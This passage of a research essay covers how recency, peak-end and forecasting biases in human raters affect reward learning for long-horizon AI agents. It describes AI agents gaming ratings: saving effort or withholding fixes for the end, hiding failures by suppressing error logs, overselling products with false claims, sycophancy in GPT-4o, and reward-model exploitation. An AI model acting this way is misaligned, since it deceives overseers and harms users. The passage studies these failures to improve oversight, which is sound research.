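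Charts did not remove the extra weight on peaks and endings. A looser count includes every student whose judgements rose with the peak and end after allowing for the sum and the average. That was 55% of students with the bar chart and 30% with the plain number list. These percentages are unstable, because there were fewer than 40 students per format. Even the two number lists gave different results, which Liersch and McKenzie think is probably chance. Still, a display that fixes duration neglect may not also fix salience bias.

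The experiment also shows how group averages can exaggerate the peak–end rule. Across the whole number-list group, the average judgement of each episode correlated 0.87 with its plain average and 0.84 with the average of its peak and end, so the two rules seem to fit about equally well. After Liersch and McKenzie removed the 19% of students (about seven people) who mainly followed the peak–end rule, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.63. A few strongly biased raters can make a whole group look mildly biased, and a single γ fitted to the group would then describe almost none of its members.

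This may help to reconcile these experiments with the meta-analysis, in which Alaybek and colleagues found the peak–end effect robust across all the conditions they examined. Because the peak and end correlate with the average of all moments, they would still correlate with verdicts, possibly strongly, in a condition where people averaged every moment and gave the peak and end no extra weight.

In a study of well-being, Back and colleagues (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether people gave a global judgement or answered a more specific question, and on whether a "peak" or an "end" meant a moment, a day or a week. For an agent that works for six hours, the ending could similarly mean the last action, the last subtask or the final report, and a rater might overweight one of these but not the others.

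### The bias as an assumption in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often take the bias from psychology and choose its strength themselves. For example, Lee and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for B-Pref's myopic rater without measuring the bias in people, and they acknowledge that their simulated raters may not exactly match real behaviour. They used this value on clips of 50 steps in walking tasks and 25 steps in robot-arm tasks.

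Such a number is hard to interpret psychologically because it applies per step, not per second. At γ = 0.9, a step loses half its weight after 6.6 more steps. If a robot acts 20 times a second, the rater's impression of any moment halves in a third of a second, which is an extreme bias. If an agent takes one step a minute, the impression halves in about six and a half minutes, which is a fairly ordinary fading of memory.

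Lee and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before asking for any ratings, and rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both often did poorly with raters who made random errors, either by reversing 10% of their choices or by choosing with the logistic rule. Lee and colleagues also included the myopic rater in this comparison, but when they discuss the results, they name only the random errors as a cause of poor performance.

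Recency may matter little in some of these tasks. Once a simulated robot walks steadily, it earns about the same reward on every step, so raters will prefer the better of two steady clips however they weight the steps. Steady walking is therefore a poor test of whether an algorithm can cope with recency bias in longer, more varied tasks.

Other designers use the peak–end rule to decide which moments need a label. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to save time for video-game players who label their own emotions from a recording. The software predicts where a player's emotions changed sharply, has the player label only the moments around those points and interpolates the rest. In a study with 25 participants, this reduced mental workload without lowering label quality. The result supports skipping uneventful stretches, but the study didn't measure how much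 those stretches would have counted in an overall verdict.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with AI systems, cites research for the opposite assumption, that early turns disproportionately affect how good an interaction seems. Its scoring rule sets the weight of the first two turns separately and divides the rest equally among the remaining turns. The main results use a weight of 0.10 for each of the first two turns, so all turns in a ten-turn conversation count equally. If the conversation ends after five turns, the last three each have a weight of about 0.27, which favours the end.

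### Corrections to a robot arm

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used data from 120 people who supervised a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They could stop the arm at any point and guide it along a different path. Wang and Fitzgerald tried to learn from 876 of these corrections how good each moment had seemed to the person watching.

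One study compared two assumptions about the period before a person corrects a robot. The first was that the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person steps in. The second, inspired by the peak–end rule, was that the value rises to a peak and then falls. The data did not include the time of the peak, so the algorithm had to estimate that too. A second network then used the last ten seconds of learned values to predict how long it would be before the person intervened.

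The steady decline gave better forecasts, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11 for the peak pattern. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried fading the earlier values before the second network read them, using factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 per step. Five of the six ways of learning values gave the best forecasts with no fading. For the steady decline, a fading factor of 0.7 raised the average error across the other settings from 1.18 to 1.49 seconds.

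These results are weak evidence against recency and salience biases in ratings. The participants were deciding when to interrupt a run, and nobody asked them to sum it up afterwards. Someone can watch a whole run attentively, intervene at the right moment and still remember mostly the near-collision. The data also include only runs in which someone became dissatisfied, so it is unsurprising that value tended to fall towards the end.

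The peak pattern also differs from the peak–end rule. Wang and Fitzgerald's peak is the best moment before a decline, whereas the rule's peak can be the worst moment, and their data contain no overall judgment for the rule to explain. The fading factor changes the information that a forecasting program receives, so it doesn't measure human memory. A program may need earlier values to detect a trend even if the person has forgotten them.

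### Ratings of whole conversations

Conversations with chatbots offer a more direct test, because researchers can collect ratings for each reply and for the whole conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, collected both from crowdworkers who chatted with one of four chatbots, with about 68 conversations per chatbot. The workers marked which of the chatbot's six replies they found engaging, human-like or interesting, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities.

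Smith and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the final rating from the marks on all six replies. Later replies generally had larger coefficients, which they describe as "a possible recency bias". This evidence is relevant because it measures how people weight replies when judging an AI system, but the pattern has at least two other explanations.

The first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries, which are hard to tell apart in quality. In a related test where workers chose between two chatbots' replies, their choices were closer to an even split in the first turn or two than later. Marks on early replies may therefore be noisier, and a noisy predictor tends to get a smaller coefficient even if workers weight every reply equally. Later marks may also include a judgement of earlier replies. For example, a worker may mark down the sixth reply because it contradicts the second.

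Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues also found that later turns had more effect on ratings of whole conversations (*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, 2021). Some of their data came from 687 spoken conversations between real users and an AI system, averaging 11.7 turns. Users rated their own conversations. An annotator later marked each of the system's responses as acceptable or faulty and rated the whole conversation.

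The average of the annotator's marks correlated reasonably well with the annotator's overall rating but not with the user's. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the annotator could reread the conversation, whereas the user may have forgotten parts of it because it was spoken. If they are right, a written record would bring raters closer to the standard preference model. But the annotator's overall rating was compared with the annotator's own marks, while the user's was compared with someone else's. The user may have disagreed with the annotator about which responses were good. To test whether forgetting explains the difference, the researchers would need each user's own judgement of each turn.

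In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), success in the final turn again had more influence than the preceding turns. Success meant a suggestion that worked for the user, in a system designed to help people complete tasks. The extra weight on the ending could be entirely justified, since someone who wants a restaurant has good reason to care most about whether the conversation ended with one.

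*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) reports that the first turns of a search session counted more than later ones toward users' satisfaction with the whole session. It modelled session satisfaction as a weighted sum of satisfaction with each turn, with weights that depended on the turn's position. If this is a bias, it is a primacy bias rather than a recency bias. It may also reflect what people want from a search, since a good first answer can save them the rest of the session.

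The same researchers let each turn's weight depend on how satisfactory the turn was, and found that highly rated turns counted for more than poorly rated ones. If striking failures dominated people's judgements, we would expect the opposite. The researchers think the low ratings, which came from outside assessors, were probably less reliable. If so, the finding is weak evidence for or against a salience bias.

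A striking failure can also deserve more weight than an average gives it. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) describes a conversation whose turns averaged 3.7, which would normally indicate success, but which was rated 1.0 overall because it failed. An agent can handle every step politely and competently without ever doing what the user asked. A correction that pulled the overall rating towards the average of the turns would reward such an agent.

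*SENSE-7* (2025) contains data that could test salience more carefully. In 695 conversations with AI systems, averaging about ten turns each, people rated the system's empathy both turn by turn and overall. The dataset also tags every conversation in which at least one turn was rated "poor". In a ten-turn conversation, each turn has a tenth of the weight in a plain average, so we could check whether a single poor turn lowers the overall rating by more than that. The test would need to account for whether the task succeeded, which had a correlation of 0.62 with overall empathy ratings.

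These conversations are all short, with averages of 6 to 15 turns in the samples that report length, and the raters were usually judging a conversation rather than a piece of work. These samples can't show how someone would judge an agent that had spent a day editing files and running programs, when the rater would never see most of that work.

### AI judges

Developers also use AI systems to judge other AI systems. These judges may have learned from human writing to emphasise endings and dramatic failures, even though they don't forget the beginning of a log the way a person does.

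In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), four people each talked with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, while Anthropic's language model Claude supplied the robot's side of the conversation. Both the person and the model rated the interaction after every turn and again at the end. The people's average enjoyment rating rose from 3.92 across the turns to 4.50 at the end, and the model's rose from 4.29 to 4.50. Neither would have risen if the final ratings had been unbiased averages of the turns.

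One person's ratings fit the peak–end rule particularly well. As the conversation became more philosophical, they rated how strange it felt from 2 up to 5 over four turns, then gave it a 5 again afterwards. The model rated the strangeness at 2 throughout. The last turn was also the most intense, so we can't separate recency from salience, and four conversations are far too few to estimate either. The model's higher ratings afterwards could also reflect a general tendency to rate generously in a final questionnaire.

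### An experiment that would measure the bias

We can adapt the early-and-late comparison to long tasks by choosing events whose value doesn't depend on their order. Suppose a software agent spends several hours fixing ten unrelated bugs, and one of the fixes is flawed. The finished program will be the same whether the flawed fix comes first, last or anywhere in between, so the program's final state can't explain a difference in ratings.

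Each rater would see one version and rate the agent's work as a whole. All raters would get the same description of the finished program, so those who saw the flaw early would know the agent never repaired it. We could then compare how much the same flaw lowers the rating when it is in the first fix and when it is in the last. If the weights follow the recency formula, with γ applying per fix, we could calculate γ directly from this comparison.

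| Penalty for a flaw in the first fix, relative to the last | Implied γ per fix |
| --- | --- |
| 130% | 1.03 (primacy) |
| 100% | 1.00 (no bias) |
| 70% | 0.96 |
| 39% | 0.90 |

Placing the flaw in the middle of some versions would test whether the formula fits how raters weight flaws by position. If raters penalised both early and late flaws more than those in the middle, no single γ could describe their judgments.

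The experiment would need to be much larger than most of those above. Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale vary between raters with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between early and late flaws, we would need about 175 raters in each group. Asking each rater to judge several runs would reduce this number, but raters might guess the purpose of the experiment after a few long runs.

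Salience still needs a separate test. One group of people could compare written descriptions of flaws and decide, for example, how many small formatting errors would be as bad as one lost file. If they settled on five, other raters could judge one run with a lost file and another with five formatting errors. If those raters consistently judged the first run worse, they would be giving the lost file more weight than people do when they consider its harm directly. As before, though, the written description might have understated the harm.

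We could repeat both tests with runs of twenty minutes and six hours, and have some raters watch a recording while others search a log. This would show whether recency bias grows with run length, as the photograph experiment suggests, and whether a written record reduces it. AI judges could rate the same runs, and they would be cheap enough to test with the flaw in every position. Comparing their ratings with the human raters' would show whether they share the same bias or have a different one.

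## When weight on the ending is a judgement about the future

A rater who prefers plan B to plan A may not be biased. Suppose the 50 steps they watched come from the middle of a longer task, and each plan continues to earn at the rate it had when the clip stopped. Plan A has earned 50 and adds 1 with every further step, while plan B has earned 20 and adds 2. After 30 more steps they are level at 80, and from then on B is ahead. If the task has a hundred steps left, B is clearly the better plan, and a rater who picks it has made a sensible forecast.

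Such a forecast can produce almost the same answers as recency bias. The rater with γ = 0.9 picks B about 96% of the time. Another rater has a perfect memory, adds up every reward and expects both plans to continue for another 33 steps. This rater puts B ahead by 86 to 83 and picks it 95% of the time. Only the first rater has made a mistake, but a designer who sees only the choices can't tell the two apart.

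### The regret model

Knox and colleagues turned their suspicion that raters care where a clip ends into a preference model. It scores a clip by its regret, or shortfall from the best that an agent could have done from the same starting point. Write V for the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that a perfect agent would collect from there onwards. If chance plays no part in the task, then

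regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

The part in brackets is what the agent earned during the clip plus the most it could still earn afterwards. A clip without mistakes has a regret of 0, and every mistake raises it. The probability that a rater prefers the first clip is the usual logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's.

Suppose a robot loses a point on every step until it reaches a goal six steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

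| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V(start) | −6 | −6 |
| V(end) | −4 | −8 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The standard preference model, which uses only partial return, predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either clip. The regret model predicts that the rater picks the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

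The starting point matters because some agents begin in trouble. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because the car hasn't lost any points yet, while regret favours the second because the car did as well as it could from a bad start.

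When chance plays a part, the regret model compares the average result of each action with that of the best available action, so winning the lottery doesn't make buying the ticket a good decision. The model therefore assumes that raters judge decisions and ignore luck, and that they can recognise good play.

### What raters of delivery routes took into account

Knox and colleagues tested the model with the delivery-van game described earlier, on a map of 10 by 10 squares. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them the game by having them drive the van. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move routes. The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices.

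To test whether prospects mattered separately from partial return, the researchers grouped pairs of routes by their difference in partial return. Within these groups, people still tended to choose the route that did more to improve the van's position, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

They also fitted a model in which each of the three quantities in the regret formula could have any weight. In the table, the weight on partial return is set to 1.

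| | Value of the start | Partial return | Value of the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard preference model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People counted a point that the van could still earn as worth nearly as much as a point it had already earned. An unbiased forecaster would do roughly the same, while a rater who exaggerated the importance of the final position would count the possible point as worth more than the earned one. People adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as the regret model requires.

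The regret model also predicted new choices better than the partial return model, with an average log loss of 0.573 compared with 0.620. Guessing would give 0.693. The model with fitted weights did better still, at 0.548. The gap between regret and partial return might be smaller on ordinary clips, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

Forgetting is unlikely to explain these results, since three moves are easy to remember. But these raters were unusually well placed to predict what would happen next, because they knew what everything was worth and had driven on the same map. Someone rating an hour from the middle of a software project may be much less able to predict what will follow.

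The researchers then trained agents on the choices and scored their driving on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. With all 1,812 choices, both preference models led to near-perfect driving. With samples of about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often, although the difference was not significant for the smallest samples.

In an earlier round of 1,437 choices, the regret model scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. Most of this failure came from comparing clips of equal length and had little to do with endings. If the two clips in a pair have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of the predicted choices. The partial return model therefore could not determine whether each move lost or gained a point, and if moves gain points, the van can score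 more by driving on than by arriving. Partial return's score recovered when the researchers added pairs in which some routes ended early.

### When the algorithm mistakes regret for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what an algorithm learns if raters judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by partial return. The regret of a clip is the sum, over its steps, of how much each action lost compared with the best one available. The *advantage* of an action is that loss with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. An algorithm that fits step rewards so that their sums explain the raters' choices will learn the advantages and treat them as rewards. In the robot example, it would assign 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away, although each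 step earns −1.

If the algorithm learns the advantages exactly, the mistake does no harm. An agent can get a total of at most 0, and only by taking a best action at every step. Training may even be faster, because the agent gets immediate feedback on whether each action was good.

Treating learned advantages as rewards causes problems because they are only approximate. If every best action comes out at 0.1 instead of 0, an agent that goes in circles for a thousand steps collects a total reward of 100, so it never finishes. If every action comes out negative, the agent will hurry to finish, even when its task is to keep going. Which error occurs depends on whether any loop, a series of actions that returns the agent to where it started, has a positive total. Across 1,080 training runs with simulated raters, Knox and colleagues found that the presence of such a loop strongly predicted when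 treating the advantages as rewards would help or hurt.

The danger is therefore greatest when the agent's actions affect how long a task lasts, as they do in most work for long-horizon agents. One partial remedy is to include clips that run past the end of the task and fix the reward for each extra step at 0. This gives the algorithm a reference point, and it greatly improved performance in 30 simulated grid worlds. A simpler remedy is to skip reinforcement learning and have the agent take whichever action has the highest learned advantage, so that errors can't build up around a loop.

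The damage can be worse if the reward model rewards being in a promising situation instead of taking a good action. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the standard method can produce such a reward model when raters compare single steps and care about what those steps lead to. The learned reward for a situation then equals its value, apart from a constant.

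Suppose an agent has to wait about 100 steps for a chance to enter a doorway. It loses 1 point for each step it stands in the doorway, and it gets 100 points once for entering the room beyond, after which it must wait again. An agent that always walks through earns just under 1 point per step on average. Now suppose the reward model has learned to give 5 points for each step in the doorway, because the doorway leads to the room. An agent trained on this reward will stay in the doorway, where it gets 5 learned points per step but actually loses 1. Walking through would earn it only about 1 learned point per step.

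According to Marklund and colleagues, this failure is likely when the agent can't often return to the situations that are actually rewarding, but can stay in or keep returning to a promising one that gives little reward. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward model rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

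### Forecasts based on false beliefs

The regret model uses the true value of each situation under perfect play, but raters have only their own beliefs about what will happen. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) therefore scores a clip by its "bootstrapped return", which is its partial return plus the rater's estimate of the rewards still to come, whether or not that estimate is right.

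In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it takes a step to the left, and in a longer clip it gets nearer the treasure. A rater who knows that the left edge is a dead end prefers the longer clip, while a rater who thinks the grid wraps round prefers the step to the left, expecting the robot to reappear on the right beside the treasure. Both raters want the same thing, but if the designer assumes that both understand the grid, the second rater's choice looks like evidence that moving left is valuable in itself.

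Marklund and Van Roy's method learns the reward and the rater's forecast as two separate functions and trains the agent only on the reward, which is the same approach as modelling a bias and training without it. They tested it with two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 25-square grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both. But when the two clips in a pair never ended in the same place, it needed about 15,000 choices, a lot for so small a grid, to get the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. The method also assumes that the forecast depends only on the final situation and that the raters' choices follow the logistic rule.

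If raters do not forecast, the method still works, because it can learn a forecast of 0 everywhere. Assuming partial return when raters do forecast is riskier, because the learned rewards then depend on which clips the designer shows. Suppose action X earns 0 and action Y earns 0.5, but the rater values the final position at 1 in the clip with X and at −1 in the clip with Y. The clips are then worth 1 and −0.5 to the rater, who chooses the one with X about 82% of the time. If most of the data look like this, the algorithm will learn a higher reward for X than for Y.

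Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), tested whether beliefs about how the world works change people's feedback. In a randomised trial, 211 people, mostly students, helped plan routes for a cartoon elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable and the edges safe, while the others read that it was slippery and the elf might slide off. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf walk, so participants couldn't correct their beliefs by watching.

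The people warned about slipping favoured routes that avoided the edges, and the two groups' feedback differed by about one standard deviation. Participants' ratings of how likely the elf was to slip accounted for roughly half of this difference on grassy maps and a third on icy ones. Some of the rest may have come from people giving the feedback they thought the instructions called for. The effect was similar whether people compared routes, corrected them or blocked them with obstacles, so changing the type of feedback probably wouldn't remove it. However, Shaheen and colleagues gave people blunt and opposite descriptions of a very simple world, and real raters' misconceptions may be subtler.

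Raters also need a view of how capable the agent is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who imagines perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and an imperfect agent trained on that preference may drive off the cliff. In a study with human raters, Dandekar and colleagues found that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and that simple prompts could change those beliefs. They argue that raters should judge an action by what the agent will be able to do after training, which may be far from perfect.

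*SP3O* (2026) likewise assumes that raters judge a clip by how the agent they are watching would continue, which requires less of them than knowing the best possible continuation. Similarly, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a rater's preference between two of a language model's partial solutions can reverse depending on whether they expect the reasoning to recover or go wrong.

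### Unfinished clips and finished work

Removing the extra weight raters give to the ending may discard useful information when a clip is cut from the middle of a task. In chess, the only reward comes when the game is over. If raters of a ten-move clip ignored what might happen next, nearly every comparison would be a tie. An AI judge that discarded labels favouring a strong final position would similarly lose the evidence about which moves help to win.

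Even a perfectly accurate forecast doesn't justify training the agent on the end-weighted score. An agent that reaches a promising position will collect the later rewards that make it promising. If the reward model also gives the agent credit for reaching the position, it counts those later rewards twice, unless it subtracts the value of the position the agent left, as an advantage function does. The forecast therefore belongs in the preference model but usually not in the reward.

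Confusing a forecast with recency bias doesn't always matter. In the two-plan example, a rater who expects 33 more steps and a rater with γ = 0.9 both choose as they do because each late step of plan B is worth 2. If the designer learns this value correctly under either explanation, an agent that adds up rewards over the whole task will follow plan A when the task ends at step 50 and plan B when a hundred steps remain. The confusion does more harm if the rater expects rewards of a kind that never appear in the clips, because a recency model can then fit the choice only by assigning the wrong values to the visible rewards.

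Once a task is finished, there are no further steps to forecast, only what happens to the things the agent leaves behind. Knox and colleagues show that regret gives the same predictions as partial return if nothing is random and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task.

Suppose an agent spends six hours writing a program that people then use for years. A rater who bases most of the rating on the finished program isn't showing recency bias, because nearly all the benefit comes after the run. Lasting harm counts the same way whenever it happened, so the loss of a file that the agent deleted in the first hour and never restored is also part of the final state. Losses that leave no trace in the final state, such as an hour a colleague spent answering needless questions, belong in the partial return.

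A last message doesn't deserve this extra weight just for being pleasing. It may be worth something to the reader, but no more than an equally pleasing message in the first hour. It deserves more weight if it contains something the user will act on, such as a list of tests that still fail. A false statement that every test passed also changes the rater's forecast, but it doesn't change the program. Marklund and Van Roy note the related danger that, when raters can't see everything the agent did, training may favour runs that look good over runs that are good.

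### Holding the final state fixed

A designer can separate forecasting from recency bias by reordering events without changing the final state. If two clips share a start state and an end state, they have the same V(start) and the same V(end), so their difference in regret is just their difference in partial return. The rater's beliefs about the future also cancel, even if they are false. When simulating raters, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this by comparing whole trajectories with the same start and end states.

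Now suppose both clips also contain the same rewards in a different order. Their partial returns are equal, so a rater who only adds up the rewards and forecasts what comes next should pick each clip half the time. A rater with a recency bias will favour the clip in which the good events come late. In a second comparison, the designer can change only what raters know about the future, by showing them all the same clips and telling some that the task ends with the clip and others that it continues for another hour.

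| What the designer changes | Rater who forecasts | Rater with a recency bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of events, with the same final state | No preference between the orders | Prefers good events late |
| How much of the task remains, with the same clips | Preference can change | Preference stays the same |

A rater may do both, in which case both changes will affect the answers. The first comparison then measures the recency bias without the effect of the forecast.

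In the van game, for example, two routes could start and end on the same squares and cross the same kinds of road, with one passing a coin on its first move and the other on its last. With three moves and γ = 0.9, the early coin counts for 0.81 and the late one for 1, so the rater should pick the late coin about 55% of the time. We would need about 870 choices to have an 80% chance of telling 55% from 50%. With 20 moves, the early coin counts for only 0.14, the rater should pick the late one 70% of the time, and about 45 choices would be enough. Using clips that end in the same place also helped Marklund and Van Roy's method learn the reward from fewer choices.

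A rater can still learn something about the agent from the order of events, even if the order makes no difference to the result. An agent that makes its mistakes early seems to be learning, while one that makes them late seems to be getting worse. Raters who expect the agent to do more work can reasonably prefer the first. In the bug-fixing experiment proposed earlier, for example, raters could treat a late flaw as a warning about the next job. To prevent this, the designer should tell them that the agent will do no more work and that it tackled the bugs in random order. A rater who still penalizes a late flaw more than an early one then has no obvious forecast about the agent to justify doing so.

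## What each choice does to an agent on long tasks

An agent trained to maximise its predicted rating will exploit any extra weight that raters give to the ending, and it has more to gain from this on longer tasks. With γ = 0.9, harm at step 5 of a 50-step run has 0.9^45, or about 0.9%, of the weight it would have on the last step, so the agent has as much reason to avoid 1 point of harm at the end as 115 points at step 5. In a 500-step run, harm at step 5 has only about 2 parts in 10^23 of its last-step weight, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it.

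These figures assume that γ stays at 0.9 per step, as in Lee and colleagues' simulations, regardless of run length. Real raters might instead remember a long run in stages, so that an event's weight depends on how far through the run it happens. If we stretch the same fading over 500 steps, γ rises to about 0.99 and harm at step 5 keeps 0.5% of its weight. That is very little, but severe enough harm would still affect the rating.

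### Effort saved for the end

Suppose an agent has one unit of effort per step and can divide the total among the steps in any way. The value of each step is the square root of the effort spent on it, so doubling the effort less than doubles the value. Spreading the effort evenly gives the highest total value. But an agent that maximises the recency-weighted rating, with γ = 0.9, puts 88% of its effort into the last ten steps.

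| | 50 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total value with even effort | 50 | 500 |
| Total value with effort chosen to raise the rating | 31 | 97 |
| Rating with even effort | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Rating with effort chosen to raise it | 16.2 | 51.3 |

When an agent saves its effort for the end, this reduces the value by 39% in the shorter run and about 80% in the longer one, but raises the rating in both.

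Real agents can't always shift their effort so freely. If a programming agent designs a program badly in the first hour, the final version will suffer, so even a rating based only on the ending gives the agent a reason to do the early work well. The risk of neglect is greatest for things that matter in themselves but barely affect the ending, such as keeping a client's data private or not wasting a colleague's time.

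Under the peak–end rule, an agent can also raise its rating by staging high points. Suppose it fixes ten bugs at a rate of one an hour, and each fix is worth 1 when released. If the agent releases every fix immediately, the peak and the end are both 1, so the rating is 1. If it holds all the fixes until the tenth hour, the peak and the end are both 10, so the rating is 10. The finished program is the same, but users live with the bugs for a combined 45 extra hours. An agent could also let a small problem grow so that solving it looked more impressive, though this would backfire if the rater remembered the problem better than the solution.

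Even without biased raters, early damage can go unpunished if a program checks only the final result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined AI agents on a customer-service benchmark that mainly scores task completion. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved violations, such as failures to follow the company's policy. This is close to the feared pattern, because the benchmark didn't penalize the violations. But it doesn't show that the agents had learned to break rules because their training ignored violations.

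### When raters miss part of the run

A rater who has almost forgotten the start of a run is in a similar position to one who never saw it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what an agent learns from raters who see only part of what it does. In its model, raters consider everything that could have produced what they saw and judge the run by its expected value.

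In one example, the rater sees only a log. The agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second program that depends on it. It can run the installation normally, in which case a failure appears in the log, or suppress the error messages. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Compared with stopping, a visible failure costs 5 and a hidden one costs 5 + r, where r is the extra harm of not being able to fix the problem immediately. If the rater thinks there is a probability p that the log conceals a failure, the run appears to cost p(5 + r). Hiding a failure therefore gets a better rating than showing it whenever

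p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure will still prefer that run to one with a visible failure. That preference rewards the agent for hiding failures.

In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log. The user doesn't want to read the log, but the agent may produce it anyway to prove that it succeeded. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and they call hiding failures "deceptive inflation". They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, an agent that is best by the raters' estimates but not in reality must show at least one of these behaviors relative to an agent that really is best. It looks at least as good while being worse, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

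Lang and colleagues also describe an agent that steals money where nobody can see and then deposits it in full view, which is much like doing damage early and finishing strongly. Their results are theorems and worked examples, not experiments with people. The raters they model consider what they might have missed, and if they are suspicious enough, the agent doesn't benefit from hiding a failure. A rater who saw the damage and forgot it may not be suspicious. But a designer can replay an event that a rater has forgotten, if someone recorded it.

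### Ratings given too soon

Raters can also see everything an agent did but rate it before the consequences are clear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see a table of products and their features, while the shopper has to ask about them. The researchers trained small language models on comparisons made by a larger model, which played the shopper. The simulated shopper rated the conversation either immediately after deciding what to buy or after also learning whether the product met their requirements.

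A shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed utility below zero. The chatbot had learned to oversell, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K screens when none did.

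Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so no one could tell from them that one chatbot was leading people to buy the wrong things. The delay helped because the chatbot had no influence over the outcome that the shopper later saw. A separate simulation produced that outcome without using the chatbot's claims about the product. Even if the simulation were inaccurate, the chatbot would have no incentive to exaggerate.

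The shoppers rated the conversation highly because they wrongly expected the product to suit them, not because of recency bias. The conversations were too short for forgetting to matter much. Delayed ratings should help when an agent's final message makes claims that the rater can check later, but they also make the outcome the last thing the rater sees before answering. That is appropriate for a television, where the outcome is nearly all that matters. After six hours of agent work, however, a vivid good result could make the rater even less likely to think about harm done in the first hour. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

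OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

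A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The ratings were therefore only part of the cause, and they applied to individual replies, so the case can't show how people weight the parts of a long run. It does show that an extra reward for pleasing people in the moment can noticeably change a model, even when the developer combines it with other rewards.

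Predicting people's reactions accurately doesn't solve this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "love" reaction. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with real users' reactions over ten updates to a chatbot. But the researchers warn that the model would give too much weight to a positive tone if used alone, and recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

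### The polished final report

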